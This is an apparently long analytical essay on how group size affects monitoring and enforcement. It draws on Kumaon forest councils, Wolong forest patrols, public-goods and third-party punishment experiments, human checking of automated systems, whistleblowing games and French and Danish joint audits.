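Agrawal and Goyal compared averages for small, medium-sized and large villages, but did not use a regression to separate the effect of size from other differences. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) made the same criticism in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, before analysing their own data from a Chinese nature reserve.

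Age, rather than size, could explain the difference between the councils in Agrawal's five villages. The three small councils were between two and five years old in 1993, when he counted their households, while Kotuli's was 31 and Bhagartola's was 54. Agrawal replies that the two older councils met often and made rules from the beginning, so experience can't explain the difference. That is a good answer to the claim that young councils merely need practice. But the older councils also started before 1976, under a law that gave them more freedom to appoint guards and punish offenders, and they may have established an authority that a newer council could not. Agrawal doubts that this advantage would have lasted for 20 years. If size and age are linked in the same way among the other 23 councils, averages for each size can't separate the effects of the two.

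The amount of forest each household had to protect is a less likely explanation for why the larger villages raised more. It was 2 hectares in Pokhri, about half a hectare in Tangnua and 1 hectare in Kana, compared with 0.7 in Kotuli and 0.9 in Bhagartola. These villages had forests roughly in keeping with their size, unlike the imaginary village that grew while its supply of wood stayed the same.

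An experiment would avoid such problems by assigning groups their size. Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett (2019), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, came closer to this in Bangladesh by combining a randomised experiment with Maimonides' rule, named after an old limit on class sizes, which splits any group that passes a set size. Groups just above and just below the limit then differ in size for reasons unrelated to how well their members cooperate. No such rule determined the number of households in a Kumaon village. They describe their results as the first causal evidence on group size from a real-world setting.

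All three of Agrawal and Goyal's outcomes also measure effort, and a council can meet every month and pay a guard while its forest shrinks. Agrawal did measure the volume of standing wood per hectare in the five villages. It was 301 cubic metres in Kotuli and 205 in Bhagartola, compared with 179 in Pokhri, 166 in Tangnua, and 116 and 149 in the two parts of Kana's forest. The larger villages rank higher, but Agrawal warns that the small councils were too new to be responsible for the state of their forests.

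### More payers for the same guard

The number of payers varies in this study. Agrawal and Goyal examined how much villages of different sizes, such as one with ten households and one with 70, each raised to protect one forest. They did not compare forests that had one guard with similar forests that had two. Bhagartola's budget would have covered 19 months of a guard's wages. That could have paid for one guard all year and a second for seven months, but the budget doesn't show how many guards the council hired, or whether two guards would have relied on each other to go out. The decline in large villages is therefore no evidence for the volunteer's dilemma among monitors. In the model, households stop paying, while the guard works as hard as his wage requires.

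The guards also answered to the people who paid them, as in the long-lasting commons that Ostrom described. Villagers elect between five and nine council members, who choose the guard. Since 1976, the Deputy Commissioner has had to approve the appointment and may nominate one council member. The guard watches the villagers who elect the council, among others, but none of them can dismiss him alone. When a village gains households, each one pays a smaller part of his wage and has a smaller say in whether he stays.

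## Households guarding forest parcels in Wolong: how many monitors per parcel

In Kumaon, the number of households affected whether a village could pay for a guard. In the Wolong Nature Reserve, in China's Sichuan province, the government pays households to do the guarding themselves. Between one and 16 households watch each parcel, so researchers can compare forests with few monitors to forests with many, which they could not do in Kumaon. Yang and colleagues found that households patrolled most where eight or nine shared a parcel, and that forest recovered most where nine did.

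### How the reserve hired its residents

About a tenth of all wild giant pandas live in the Wolong reserve, alongside some 4,900 people in 1,200 households. Human activity had been damaging the forest since the 1970s. In 2001 the reserve joined a national programme that banned logging and paid for monitoring. The reserve's administrative bureau assigned two-thirds of the monitored area to its own staff and divided the other 40,100 hectares among about 1,100 households.

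The bureau first planned to give every household its own parcel, but marking out so many small boundaries was too difficult. It used rivers, ridges and valleys as boundaries instead, and gave larger parcels to larger groups so that the area per household stayed similar. Distant parcels also tended to go to large groups, whose members received slightly more money. Households could not choose their parcel or their partners, which removes a common problem in studies of group size: people who get on well may end up in groups of a particular size.

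Each household received about 860 yuan a year. The bureau inspected the parcels twice a year. If it found illegal logging, it cut the payment of every household in the group by the same amount, including those that had patrolled. Households avoided the deduction if they reported the culprit, and the bureau paid cash to anyone who reported illegal logging. The culprit was usually another resident, because outsiders had to get their timber past checkpoints at both ends of the only main road.

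A household therefore had a private reason to report what it saw but less reason to patrol, because if it stayed at home it lost no more than the neighbours who went out. The groups decided for themselves how often to patrol, whether to take turns and whether to punish members who never came.

### Days on patrol and trees on the map

To measure effort, Yang and colleagues asked 156 randomly chosen households how often they had patrolled in 2007 and for how long, and converted the answers into eight-hour days. Households averaged 5.2 days, and 47 of them had not patrolled at all. At the local wage of about 50 yuan a day, the average household's work was worth about 260 yuan, less than a third of what the bureau paid it.

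They then fitted a curve that allowed effort to rise with group size and later fall. Effort peaked in groups of eight or nine households, with each household patrolling 9.2 days a year. The estimate controls for each household's size, number of workers, education, income, distance from the main road, and whether it had a close relative among the local leaders. Households with such a relative patrolled 54 per cent less. Residents said in interviews that nobody dared to cut trees in the parcel of a family whose help they might need later, so a household that rarely patrols isn't necessarily guarding its forest badly.

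To measure forest change, Yang and colleagues compared satellite maps of 151 parcels from 2001 and 2007. They allowed for slope, wetness, elevation, initial forest cover and the tendency of neighbouring parcels to recover together. Their coefficients imply that forest cover grew by about 9.5 percentage points in a parcel with one household, 15.8 points with nine and 10 points with sixteen.

The evidence that forests do worse beyond nine households is weaker than the fitted curve suggests. The average parcel had only 5.3 households, and just one parcel had 15 and one had 16. The result holds without those two, but a curve of this shape has to turn down somewhere, and it would also bend if the gains only levelled off. Yang and colleagues also excluded an extreme case, a nine-household parcel where tourism development was clearing land. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removed a bad result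 at the group size that came out best.

The rise in effort up to eight or nine households is harder to explain than the fall beyond that point. In the volunteer's dilemma, each monitor does less whenever another joins. But in Wolong the forest grew with the group, so a new household brought more land to watch and could not just take over its neighbours' patrols.

The peak in effort per household doesn't show that a parcel with twelve households would get more patrols if the bureau removed three of them. Nine households at 9.2 days each patrol for 83 days a year. The fitted curve drops by at most about a day between nine households and twelve, so twelve would patrol for about 98 days or more, though their parcel would probably be a third larger and so get fewer days per hectare. The forest results can't settle the question either, because they control for both parcel size and parcel size per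 household. Together these determine the number of households, so adding a household always changes at least one of them.

Some of the rise may also come from how the bureau formed the groups. Larger groups tended to have parcels further away, and Yang and colleagues counted the walk there and back as part of the patrol. Larger groups also received more pay. Yang and colleagues point out that effort rises in a straight line with distance and with pay, so neither would produce a peak. That is a fair defence of the fall after nine households, but distance and pay could still explain part of the earlier rise. A further check relies on the assumption that distance and pay affect effort only by changing group size, which is hard to accept when a longer walk itself counts as effort.

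### Free-riding and the neighbours' complaints

Yang and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing forces. Members of a larger group can more easily leave the patrols to others, but more people can object if they do. One resident said that only one person would complain if he skipped patrols in a group of two, but nine might in a group of ten.

They estimated both forces from a 2009 survey of 113 households in groups of two or more. A household counted as a free-rider if it took the payment but said it did no monitoring, as 24 per cent did. Residents had reason to exaggerate their patrols, so the true share may be higher. A group counted as having strong enforcement if it punished members who skipped patrols, for example by cutting their share of the payment or criticising them. Such groups included 38 per cent of households.

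The method, path analysis, estimates several links at once. Each additional household raised the tendency to free-ride by 0.146 and the tendency to have strong enforcement by 0.103, while strong enforcement lowered free-riding by 0.522. Yang and colleagues read these as changes of 15, 10 and 52 per cent. The figures can't be percentage points, because going from two households to sixteen would then raise the chance of free-riding by more than 200 points. The software they used normally reports such results on the probit scale, where an increase of 0.146 would raise the chance of free-riding by perhaps three to five percentage points here.

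An extra household still increases free-riding overall. It adds 0.146 directly and, by encouraging enforcement, removes 0.103 × 0.522, or about 0.054, which is a little over a third of the direct increase. Because the method assumes linear relationships, the net increase is the same at every group size. The analysis therefore supports the existence of both effects, but it doesn't show that enforcement outweighs free-riding in small groups and the reverse in large ones, as the explanation of the peak requires. If larger groups had more free-riders throughout, then either the members who did patrol must have patrolled considerably more in groups of eight or nine, or something else must have raised the average.

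The evidence that patrols affect the forest is also indirect. The survey might reach only two of the ten households that shared a parcel, so Yang and colleagues could not compare a parcel's total patrols with its forest. They infer the link from the similar shapes of the two curves and from related work, which found that panda habitat recovered faster where households monitored it than where the bureau's staff did.

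### A model in which medium-sized groups do worst

In *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*, Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015) reached the opposite conclusion about size, using a mathematical model inspired by Wolong. They use "implicated punishment" to mean a fine on a whole group when one member breaks the rules.

In the model, people meet in random groups of n. Each can contribute an amount c or nothing. The contributions grow by a factor of r and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only r/n of each unit they put in. An authority checks the group with probability p, and if anyone has not contributed, every member pays a fine d. Each contributor then punishes the non-contributors with probability q. For each non-contributor punished, the punisher loses α and the non-contributor loses β. Behaviour that earns higher payoffs spreads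 through the population.

If x is the share of people who contribute, contributing pays better when

d × p × x^(n−1) + p × q × (n−1) × [(α + β) × x − α] > c × (1 − r/n).

The right-hand side is the net cost of contributing, which grows with group size. The first term on the left is what a contributor gains by sparing the group a fine. It shrinks quickly as n rises, because one person's contribution prevents the fine only if all the others also contribute. The second term is the punishment a contributor avoids, minus the cost of punishing others. Once enough people contribute, this term grows with group size, since a non-contributor faces more potential punishers.

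The result is a tipping point in the share of contributors. Everyone ends up contributing if the share starts above it, and nobody does if it starts below. A low tipping point therefore favors cooperation. The table shows the tipping point for the values that Chen and colleagues plotted (r = 3, c = d = β = 1, p = q = 0.5 and α = 0.3), beside the forest gains implied by the Wolong coefficients.

| Group size | Tipping point in the model | Gain in forest cover in Wolong (percentage points) |
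|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 13.5 |
| 6 | 53% | 15.0 |
| 9 | 49% | 15.8 |
| 12 | 44% | 14.7 |
| 16 | 40% | 10.2 |

*Calculated from the formula of Chen and colleagues and the coefficients of Yang and colleagues.*

Groups of six do worst in the model because they are large enough to make the shared fine hard to avoid but too small to contain many punishers. Chen and colleagues suggest that this pattern did not show up in the field study partly because its groups covered a narrow range of sizes. The narrow range can't be the whole reason, because with these values the worst size is well inside Wolong's range.

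Large groups succeed in the model because contributors are as willing to punish in a group of 16 as in a group of four. When everyone else in a group of 16 contributes, a person who doesn't can expect to lose 3.75 to punishment, nearly four times the contribution. But punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, so each contributor could leave it to somebody else, which is second-order free-riding. If q fell in inverse proportion to the number of other members, the second term would stop growing, the tipping point would rise with every person added, and large groups would do worst.

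Wolong also differs from the model in ways that could matter. Its households keep the same neighbours for years and have reputations to protect, while the model's players move between random groups. The bureau deducts money for logging, not for missed patrols, and waives the deduction for households that report the culprit. When Chen and colleagues reduced the fine on contributors in the model, cooperation became easier but the general outcome didn't change. A contributor's return in the model also shrinks as the group grows, whereas a Wolong household's payment didn't.

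The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the model gives the share of people who must already be contributing for the habit to spread, while Yang and colleagues measured days of work and forest growth. But the model weakens their explanation. Free-riding and enforcement together can favour either medium-sized groups or the smallest and largest ones, depending on how each changes with group size, and the path analysis did not measure those changes.

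### Experiments on group size and on monitoring

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet run a randomised field experiment on this subject, or anything close to one. A later study of safe water in Bangladesh by Cocciolo and colleagues came close to such an experiment on group size, though its groups installed wells instead of monitoring anyone. Shallow groundwater in the area contains arsenic, and a charity offered villagers deep wells at a subsidy of 90 to 100 per cent. The villagers had to agree unanimously on where to put each well, persuade a landowner to allow it and, in most communities, provide some cash or labour.

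The limit for splitting a village was 250 households, which gave the researchers 171 communities of different sizes. They kept the number of wells per household roughly constant, much as the bureau in Wolong had done with land.

| | 125 households | 250 households |
|---|---|---|
| Households represented at the meeting | 53% | 47% |
| Households represented by a woman | 32% | 23% |
| Meeting time per well offered | 79 minutes | 29 minutes |
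| Contributing households per well, where the community met the requirement | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Wells for which the community completed every step | 65% | 70% |
| Household water that came from a new well | 8.0% | 3.4% |

*Estimates by Cocciolo and colleagues.*

Attendance was lower in the larger communities. The overall drop could be due to chance and mostly reflects the longer walk to the meeting, but women's attendance was lower even after the researchers allowed for distance. The larger communities still got a slightly larger share of their wells, though the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Apparently a few willing households were enough to get a well, as Oliver and Marwell would have expected.

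The new wells nevertheless seem to have supplied a smaller share of people's water in the larger communities. Cocciolo and colleagues suggest that with fewer people involved, influential families may have found it easier to get wells placed where it suited them. The estimate of the wells' share is also imprecise, so this explanation is a guess about an effect that may not exist. If it is right, the wells still got built, but low participation did harm because people who might have objected to their placement weren't involved.

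*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether monitoring helps at all, in 747 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Researchers randomly chose which communities would get a programme to monitor forests, groundwater or surface water. The programme trained and paid local people to inspect the resource and report on it for at least a year. In a research brief of the same name, Purohit describes the benefits as modest. Communities with monitors used or polluted the resource less, and people there knew more about it and were more satisfied with it, but they did not consistently become more willing to protect it.

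These experiments compare communities that got the programme with communities that did not, so they provide little evidence about how many monitors are best. Four added another treatment, such as negotiation training in Liberia or text-message reminders in Uganda, but none of these treatments changed the number of monitors. In Peru each community had three monitors, according to *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (2022). In Uganda each had six. Comparing the two countries would not isolate the effect of the extra three, because the main threat to the forest came from outsiders in Peru and from residents in Uganda.

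Even the effect of having monitors is hard to measure in one country. In the Peruvian experiment, the programme saved an estimated 8.4 hectares of forest per community in the first year, but the margin of error ran from a saving of 19.4 hectares to an extra loss of 2.6. The difference between three monitors and six would be smaller still, so an experiment to detect it would probably need many more communities.

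Paying for monitors did not always lead communities to monitor. In five countries, at least 80 per cent of communities kept monitoring in every quarter, but in Brazil far fewer did. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to start monitoring where their leaders, or residents in general, had trouble coordinating.

In Uganda, monitors patrolled the village forest once a month, and *Deforestation only 'displaced' under community monitoring schemes* (2021) reports that people may simply have moved their tree cutting and grazing to places that nobody monitored. Sabrina Eisenbarth, one of the researchers, suggested in a statement from the University of Exeter (2021) that if fear of punishment had driven people there, monitoring more of the forest or making the patrols less predictable might help. Adding monitors to the same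 monthly route would not cover more forest or make the patrols less predictable.

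## Laboratory groups: do people punish, check and report less when others could

In a laboratory, unlike in a forest, researchers can change the number of monitors by editing the on-screen instructions. They have done this in experiments on punishing, checking and reporting. Individuals usually did less when someone else could also act, but whether the group as a whole did less depended on the task.

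### Groups of five and groups of ten

In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2007) had 735 students play a game in groups of five or ten. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 francs of play money and could put any part of it into a common account. Each franc in the account paid 0.375 francs (0.75 in some sessions) to every member of the group, including those who had put in nothing. Contributors therefore lost money on each franc they put in, while the group as a whole gained.

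After seeing what others had contributed, players could pay to punish them. Each point of punishment took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost 1 franc, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Depending on the session, a player could punish everyone else in the group, half of them, one of them or nobody.

Contributions were no lower in groups of ten than in groups of five. When players could punish at least half of the others, groups of five roughly maintained their initial contributions, while groups of ten eventually contributed almost everything. One reason may be that each franc contributed was worth twice as much in total to a group of ten. When each player could punish only one other person, contributions were no higher than without punishment. Free-riders also responded less to each point of punishment in those sessions, and Carpenter suggests that people resist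 a single critic but give in to several.

*Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* tested groups in which only one member could punish, and concluded that solitary punishers do restrain free-riding. In Carpenter's sessions, everyone could punish, but each person had only one possible target.

Carpenter's players spent less on punishment in larger groups. Carpenter estimates the difference at about 2.5 francs a round, when the average player spent 2.81. The estimate comes from a tobit regression, which allows a person's underlying willingness to spend to fall below zero. Actual spending can't fall below zero, so it fell by less than 2.5 francs.

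Carpenter also found that targets lost slightly fewer points in groups of ten, after allowing for what they had contributed. But this estimate combines sessions where nine people could punish the same target and sessions where only one could. Separate estimates for each type of session give the points lost by a player who contributed nothing.

| Group size | Paid to each member per franc | Points lost with one possible punisher | Points lost when everyone else could punish |
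|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 7.3 |

*Calculated from Carpenter's regressions. The last column involves four possible punishers in groups of five and nine in groups of ten.*

Nine possible punishers together took a little over twice as many points as one did, so each took about a quarter as many. Free-riding explains only part of that drop. Someone who could punish only one person had no other target to spend money on. Ten points also wiped out the target's earnings, so nine people who each punished as hard as a lone punisher would have wasted most of their money. The figures for groups of ten must rest on few cases, because hardly anybody in them contributed nothing by the end.

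Points became more expensive as one person imposed more of them, so it was cheaper to share the punishment. Nine points cost a single punisher 25 francs, but nine punishers could impose one each for 1 franc apiece. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a second volunteer's effort is wasted.

### One bystander or ten

Carpenter's punishers belonged to the group that free-riders were exploiting, so they had more reason to pay for punishment than a bystander would. Kamei (2018), in *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement*, varied the number of bystanders from one to ten in an experiment with 144 students at the University of York.

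Two players each started with 25 points and decided whether to give up 10 so that the other would receive 30. If both gave, each had 45. A player who kept the points while the other gave (a "cheat") had 55. Each bystander could then give up one point to deduct three from either player, and gained nothing by doing so. Every student answered as both player and bystander, for groups with one, two, four and ten bystanders, before learning which answer would count.

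| Bystanders | Share who punished a cheat | Average points spent by each | Total points spent | Players who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 48% |
| 2 | 56% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 53% |
| 4 | 61% | 3.6 | 14.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 56% | 2.7 | 27.2 | 71% |

*Results from Kamei. The totals multiply the average by the number of bystanders.*

In groups of ten, each bystander spent about a third less than a lone bystander did, but the group as a whole spent more than six times as much. Cheating a cooperative partner still earned slightly more than cooperating when there was one bystander (42.7 points on average against 41.9), but much less when there were four (12.3 against 35.3).

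The share of bystanders who punished hardly changed as their number grew, so there was far less free-riding than the volunteer's dilemma predicts. In that model, bystanders want to see a cheat punished but don't care who does it. If 56 per cent of them punish when there are two, the formula implies that 24 per cent will when there are four and 9 per cent when there are ten. The formula may not apply, because some people may want to punish a cheat themselves, and then somebody else's punishment is no substitute.

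The students answered much the same question four times in under an hour, so they may also have repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some free-riding. But Kamei later ran a session with 48 new students who considered only the case of ten bystanders, and they spent even more, 5.1 points each. The new students were also more cooperative as players, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

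Kamei asked the new students how much they thought other bystanders would spend on punishment. Those who expected others to punish heavily did so themselves, almost point for point. Kamei attributes this to people not wanting to leave others to bear the cost. People who like punishing may also assume that others do too.

Having more punishers also did more harm to people who had done nothing wrong. About a fifth of bystanders punished a player who had given to a partner who also gave. A single bystander took about 3 of such a player's 45 points on average, while ten bystanders together took 23. The ten also tried to deduct an average of 82 points from a cheat who had only 55, so much of what they spent on punishment had no effect.

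### Two people watching one machine

In these games, the computer showed everyone exactly what the others had done, whereas real monitors usually have to find out for themselves. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether people look less carefully when somebody else is also looking.

In Berlin, 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes running a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They had to order chemicals, change the coolant and watch an automated system that diagnosed problems in the plant. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings, which took time away from the other jobs. In half of the conditions, participants worked alone, and in the other half, each learned that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

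People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked an average of 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125, but the difference between 125 and 112 could easily be due to chance in such a small study. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen which diagnoses to check independently, they would have covered about 137, so adding a second person increased coverage by about half as much as it would have in that case.

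The pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began to check more while people with partners checked slightly less. The automated system never made a mistake during the experiment, so the partners may have learned that skipping a check was harmless.

In two later experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the system did fail. People with a partner found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. If partners missed failures independently, a drop of that size would cancel the benefit of a second monitor only if a lone monitor found at least 89 per cent of failures. So either the lone monitors were that good, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

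In other pairs in the same experiments, each person expected the researchers to tell them afterwards how well they had done individually. These people checked about as carefully as people working alone, and a pair found more failures than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment, also found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced the problem. Like a rota for forest guards, individual feedback stops people from using a colleague's work to hide their own lack of effort, but unlike a rota it keeps both people on watch.

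McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched industries other than healthcare and found only nine studies that measured the benefit of a second checker: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four psychology experiments on proofreading or searching images. None found that two people detected more errors than one. That is surprising for a practice so common in dangerous industries, but the studies were small and may have missed a benefit.

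A machine does not try to avoid its monitors, so these experiments can show whether people leave checking to a partner, but not whether an inspected party would take advantage of the reduced checking, as the woodcutter does in the inspection game.

### Telling outsiders what insiders know

In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) used a game about dividing money to study whether people report a problem they have discovered. A proposer offers shares of a pot to several people, only some of whom (the insiders) know how much is in it. The outsiders may reject an offer that looks unfair. Either one or two insiders can pay to reveal the size of the pot.

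Insiders gain by revealing that the pot is small, because outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer, but revealing that it is large helps only the outsiders. This let Choo and colleagues compare people who report for their own benefit with people who report for somebody else's.

When only one insider could report, close to 60 per cent did so, whether the pot was small or large. Adding a second possible reporter made no difference when reporting was in the insiders' own interest, but it reduced the share who reported to 20 per cent when reporting helped only the outsiders. At that rate, if the two insiders decide independently, the outsiders learn the truth 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent when there is only one insider.

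In a conference version of the study, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) concluded that whistleblowing policies should make sure people see a gain for their own group from reporting, and that free-riding among insiders need not be a concern. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one game. An employee deciding whether to expose an employer may gain from a safer company but lose a job, and it isn't obvious which of the experiment's two cases this resembles.

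### How far effort has to fall

For each task, the table compares the behavior of each person in a pair with the break-even point, at which the pair achieves no more than one person working alone.

| Task | One person alone | Each of two people | Break-even point for each | Two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a cheat (points spent) | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Checking a machine (share of diagnoses) | 78% | 59% | 53% | 87% |
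| Reporting for one's own gain | about 60% | about 60% | 37% | 84% |
| Reporting for others' gain | about 60% | 20% | 37% | 36% |

*Calculated from the results of Kamei, Cymek and colleagues, and Choo and colleagues. The break-even points for checking and reporting, and the last column for reporting, assume that the two people act independently.*

The punishers stayed well above the break-even point, the checkers came close to it, and only the insiders with nothing to gain fell below it.

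One reason for the difference may be that punishments add up. A cheat who loses 12 points to one bystander can lose another 12 to the next, so someone who wants the cheat to lose a lot can contribute even if others punish too. But once one insider has revealed the size of the pot, a second report adds nothing. A second check of the same reading also adds nothing if the first was correct.

The volunteer's dilemma should therefore describe reporting better than punishing. Insiders with a small pot face this dilemma, since each gains if anyone reports, yet they did not leave the reporting to each other. That is consistent with the game, which predicts that each person will be only slightly less likely to report when a second person could, if reporting costs little compared with the gain. Where the drop was large, insiders gained no money from a report, so a player who cared only about money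 would not have reported even when alone. The insiders who reported when alone presumably felt some obligation, and many seem to have felt it less strongly once somebody else could report.

Neither the Berlin experiments nor Choo and colleagues tested more than two potential checkers or reporters at a time, so it is unknown whether checking or reporting would fall further with a third or fourth. The evidence on punishment is a poor guide, because a third punisher can still add to a cheat's losses, while a third report gives the outsiders no new information.

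### Cheap punishment and no revenge

Punishing people in these experiments cost very little. Kamei paid participants a pound for every six points, so a lone bystander gave up about 68 pence on average to punish a cheat. Carpenter's average player spent about nine cents a round on punishment. Outside the laboratory, people who enforce a rule can lose a friendship or a livelihood, which gives them more reason to leave enforcement to others.

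The players were also mostly students dealing with strangers. Carpenter put his players into new groups after every round so they could not build reputations or take revenge. Kamei's cheats could not retaliate against the bystanders. In Wolong, by contrast, residents hesitated to offend a family whose help they might need.

Kamei argues that real bystanders might punish more than those in the experiment, because they live in the community and benefit when its members behave well. That seems right for a village whose members all want the forest to survive, but it is less convincing when the person bystanders would punish has power over them.

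People may also behave better in a laboratory than at work. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports on a similar experiment, in which people spent about 90 minutes checking for faults while working with a robot. Its researchers noted that slacking is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know somebody is watching them. One of them, Onnasch, expected a much greater loss of motivation in longer shifts of routine work with little feedback. If so, pairs at work may do worse than the pairs in Berlin.

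### Deciding together

The punishers described so far each decided for themselves. Kamei also had ten bystanders vote on how much each of them should spend on punishment, and all ten had to spend the median amount. In all four groups, the majority stopped the minority from punishing cooperative players. To punish a cheat who had exploited a cooperator, three groups settled on one or two points per bystander and the fourth settled on five. Kamei counts only the fourth as excessive, although even two points per bystander took 60 points from a cheat who had 55.

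Voting reduced the harm of having too many punishers, but when there are only two, a joint decision can remove the benefit of having a second punisher. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Altruistic Norm Enforcement and Decision-Making Format in a Dilemma* (2017), Kamei found that two bystanders who decided separately could punish heavily enough to make cheating unprofitable. A lone bystander could not, and neither could two who had to agree on a single punishment. The pair who had to agree punished about as heavily as one person would have.

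## Joint audits of company accounts: two auditors, one opinion

In France, a listed company must appoint two independent accounting firms to check its accounts. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. The company pays both firms, and both are liable if the opinion is wrong.

Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Audit*, distinguish a joint audit from a double audit, in which two firms each do the whole audit, and from a dual audit, in which each firm checks different information and issues its own opinion. OpenAI's evaluators have largely separate assignments, so their work is closer to a dual audit.

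### Sharing the work in France and Denmark

France began requiring joint audits of listed companies in 1966, after serious failures in auditing. In 1984 it extended the rule to all companies that prepare consolidated accounts, which cover a whole corporate group. The rule was still in force in 2022, when the country's audit regulator, H3C, described it in *Joint Audit in France*. Each auditor must get to know the company, judge where serious errors are most likely and decide how large an error must be to matter. The two then split the checks. In the cross-review, each examines the other's procedures, evidence and conclusions. If they still disagree, their report must give both opinions.

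Cross-review is a compromise between splitting the work, as when forest guards divide a boundary, and having everyone do all of it. Each auditor reviews the other's half, which takes less work than repeating it. The reviewer can spot a skipped check or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but is less likely to spot a forged invoice that the other auditor accepted in good faith.

Reviewers can also skimp on the review, and some French pairs were never independent. A report in 1993 found that at 20 of the 100 largest companies both auditors belonged to the same network, and the profession banned such pairs that year. A standard adopted in 2007 required an even division of work. In 2012 H3C added that it would presume a split of hours and fees to be balanced if within 60–40 and unbalanced if beyond 70–30. Each auditor must also keep proof of its cross-review in its own files, where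 inspectors can check it. Like the individual feedback in the Berlin experiments, this makes it harder for one partner to hide its own lack of effort.

The regulator H3C says in *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* that the vast majority of French joint audits are now balanced. But it was judging the results of its own supervision, and its inspectors have continued to find faults in cross-reviews.

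Denmark had a similar requirement but never specified how the two auditors should divide the work. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues date it to 1930, while H3C's comparison dates the law for listed companies to 1973. By the 1990s lopsided audits were common. One survey cited by H3C found that in more than half of Danish audits, a single firm received over 80 per cent of the fees. Danes used the term "lunch auditor" for a second auditor who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. Such extreme cases were apparently rare.

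After a scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament voted in 2001 to end the joint audit requirement from 2005. The government's stated reason was unnecessary cost. According to H3C, the share of listed companies with a single auditor rose from 68 per cent in 2005 to 98 per cent in 2019. Lobo et al. (2013) interpret the early moves to a single auditor as a market preference for single audits. But the companies making this choice were the ones being audited, and a company might drop its second auditor because it was useless or because its scrutiny was inconvenient.

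### Why a second auditor can lower the quality of evidence

The Danish experience fits the model that Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) present in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* They compare an audit by one big firm with joint audits by two big firms or by a big firm and a small one. They assume that a big firm can produce precise evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears more of the cost if the accounts turn out to be wrong, because it has more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

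They find that two big firms produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm would, for a lower fee. A big firm and a small firm produce less precise evidence than the big firm would alone. They also charge less than the big firm would alone if the small firm is almost as efficient as the big one and the big firm bears most of the cost of errors.

A simplified version with invented numbers gives the same results. Call h the precision of one auditor's evidence, meaning how closely it pins down the true figure, and H the total precision of all the evidence. If the auditors' errors are unrelated, their precisions add up. Suppose that reaching precision h costs an auditor k × h²/2, where k is 1 for a big firm and 2 for a small one, and that errors in the accounts lead to expected losses of 1,000/H. An auditor who bears a share s of those losses will keep working until a little more precision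 costs as much as it saves:

k × h = s × 1,000/H².

H includes both auditors' work, so the more one does, the less the other gains by doing more. A big firm that bears half the losses will choose a precision of 7.9 if its partner does nothing, 5 if its partner supplies 5, and 4.1 if its partner supplies 7.

Solving the equation for both auditors at once gives

H³ = 1,000 × (s/k₁ + (1 − s)/k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two firms' cost factors and s is the first firm's share of the losses. The bracket equals 1 for one big firm. It also equals 1 for two big firms, however they share the losses. With a big and a small firm it is always less than 1, because the small firm takes over part of the losses, which weakens the big firm's reason to work, and does less in response than the big firm would have done.

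| Auditors | Precision from each | Total precision | Cost of the work | Expected losses | Fee needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Two big firms | 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| A big and a small firm | 7.0 and 2.3 | 9.3 | 30 | 108 | 137 |

*The two big firms share the losses equally, and the big and small firms share them 60–40. The fee covers the work and the expected losses.*

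If the small firm is so inefficient that it does no work but still bears 40 per cent of the losses, the audit's precision falls to 8.4 and the fee the company pays rises to 154.

The result that two big firms together produce as much precision as one depends on the assumption that each extra unit of precision costs an auditor more than the last. Splitting the work then saves enough to offset each firm's weaker incentive. If every unit cost the same, two big firms that shared the losses equally would together produce about 29 per cent less precision than a single big firm.

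*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* also leaves out any fixed cost of working together, though a footnote says that such a cost could make two big firms more expensive than one. Joint audits in France do involve some duplication, because both auditors have to get to know the whole company.

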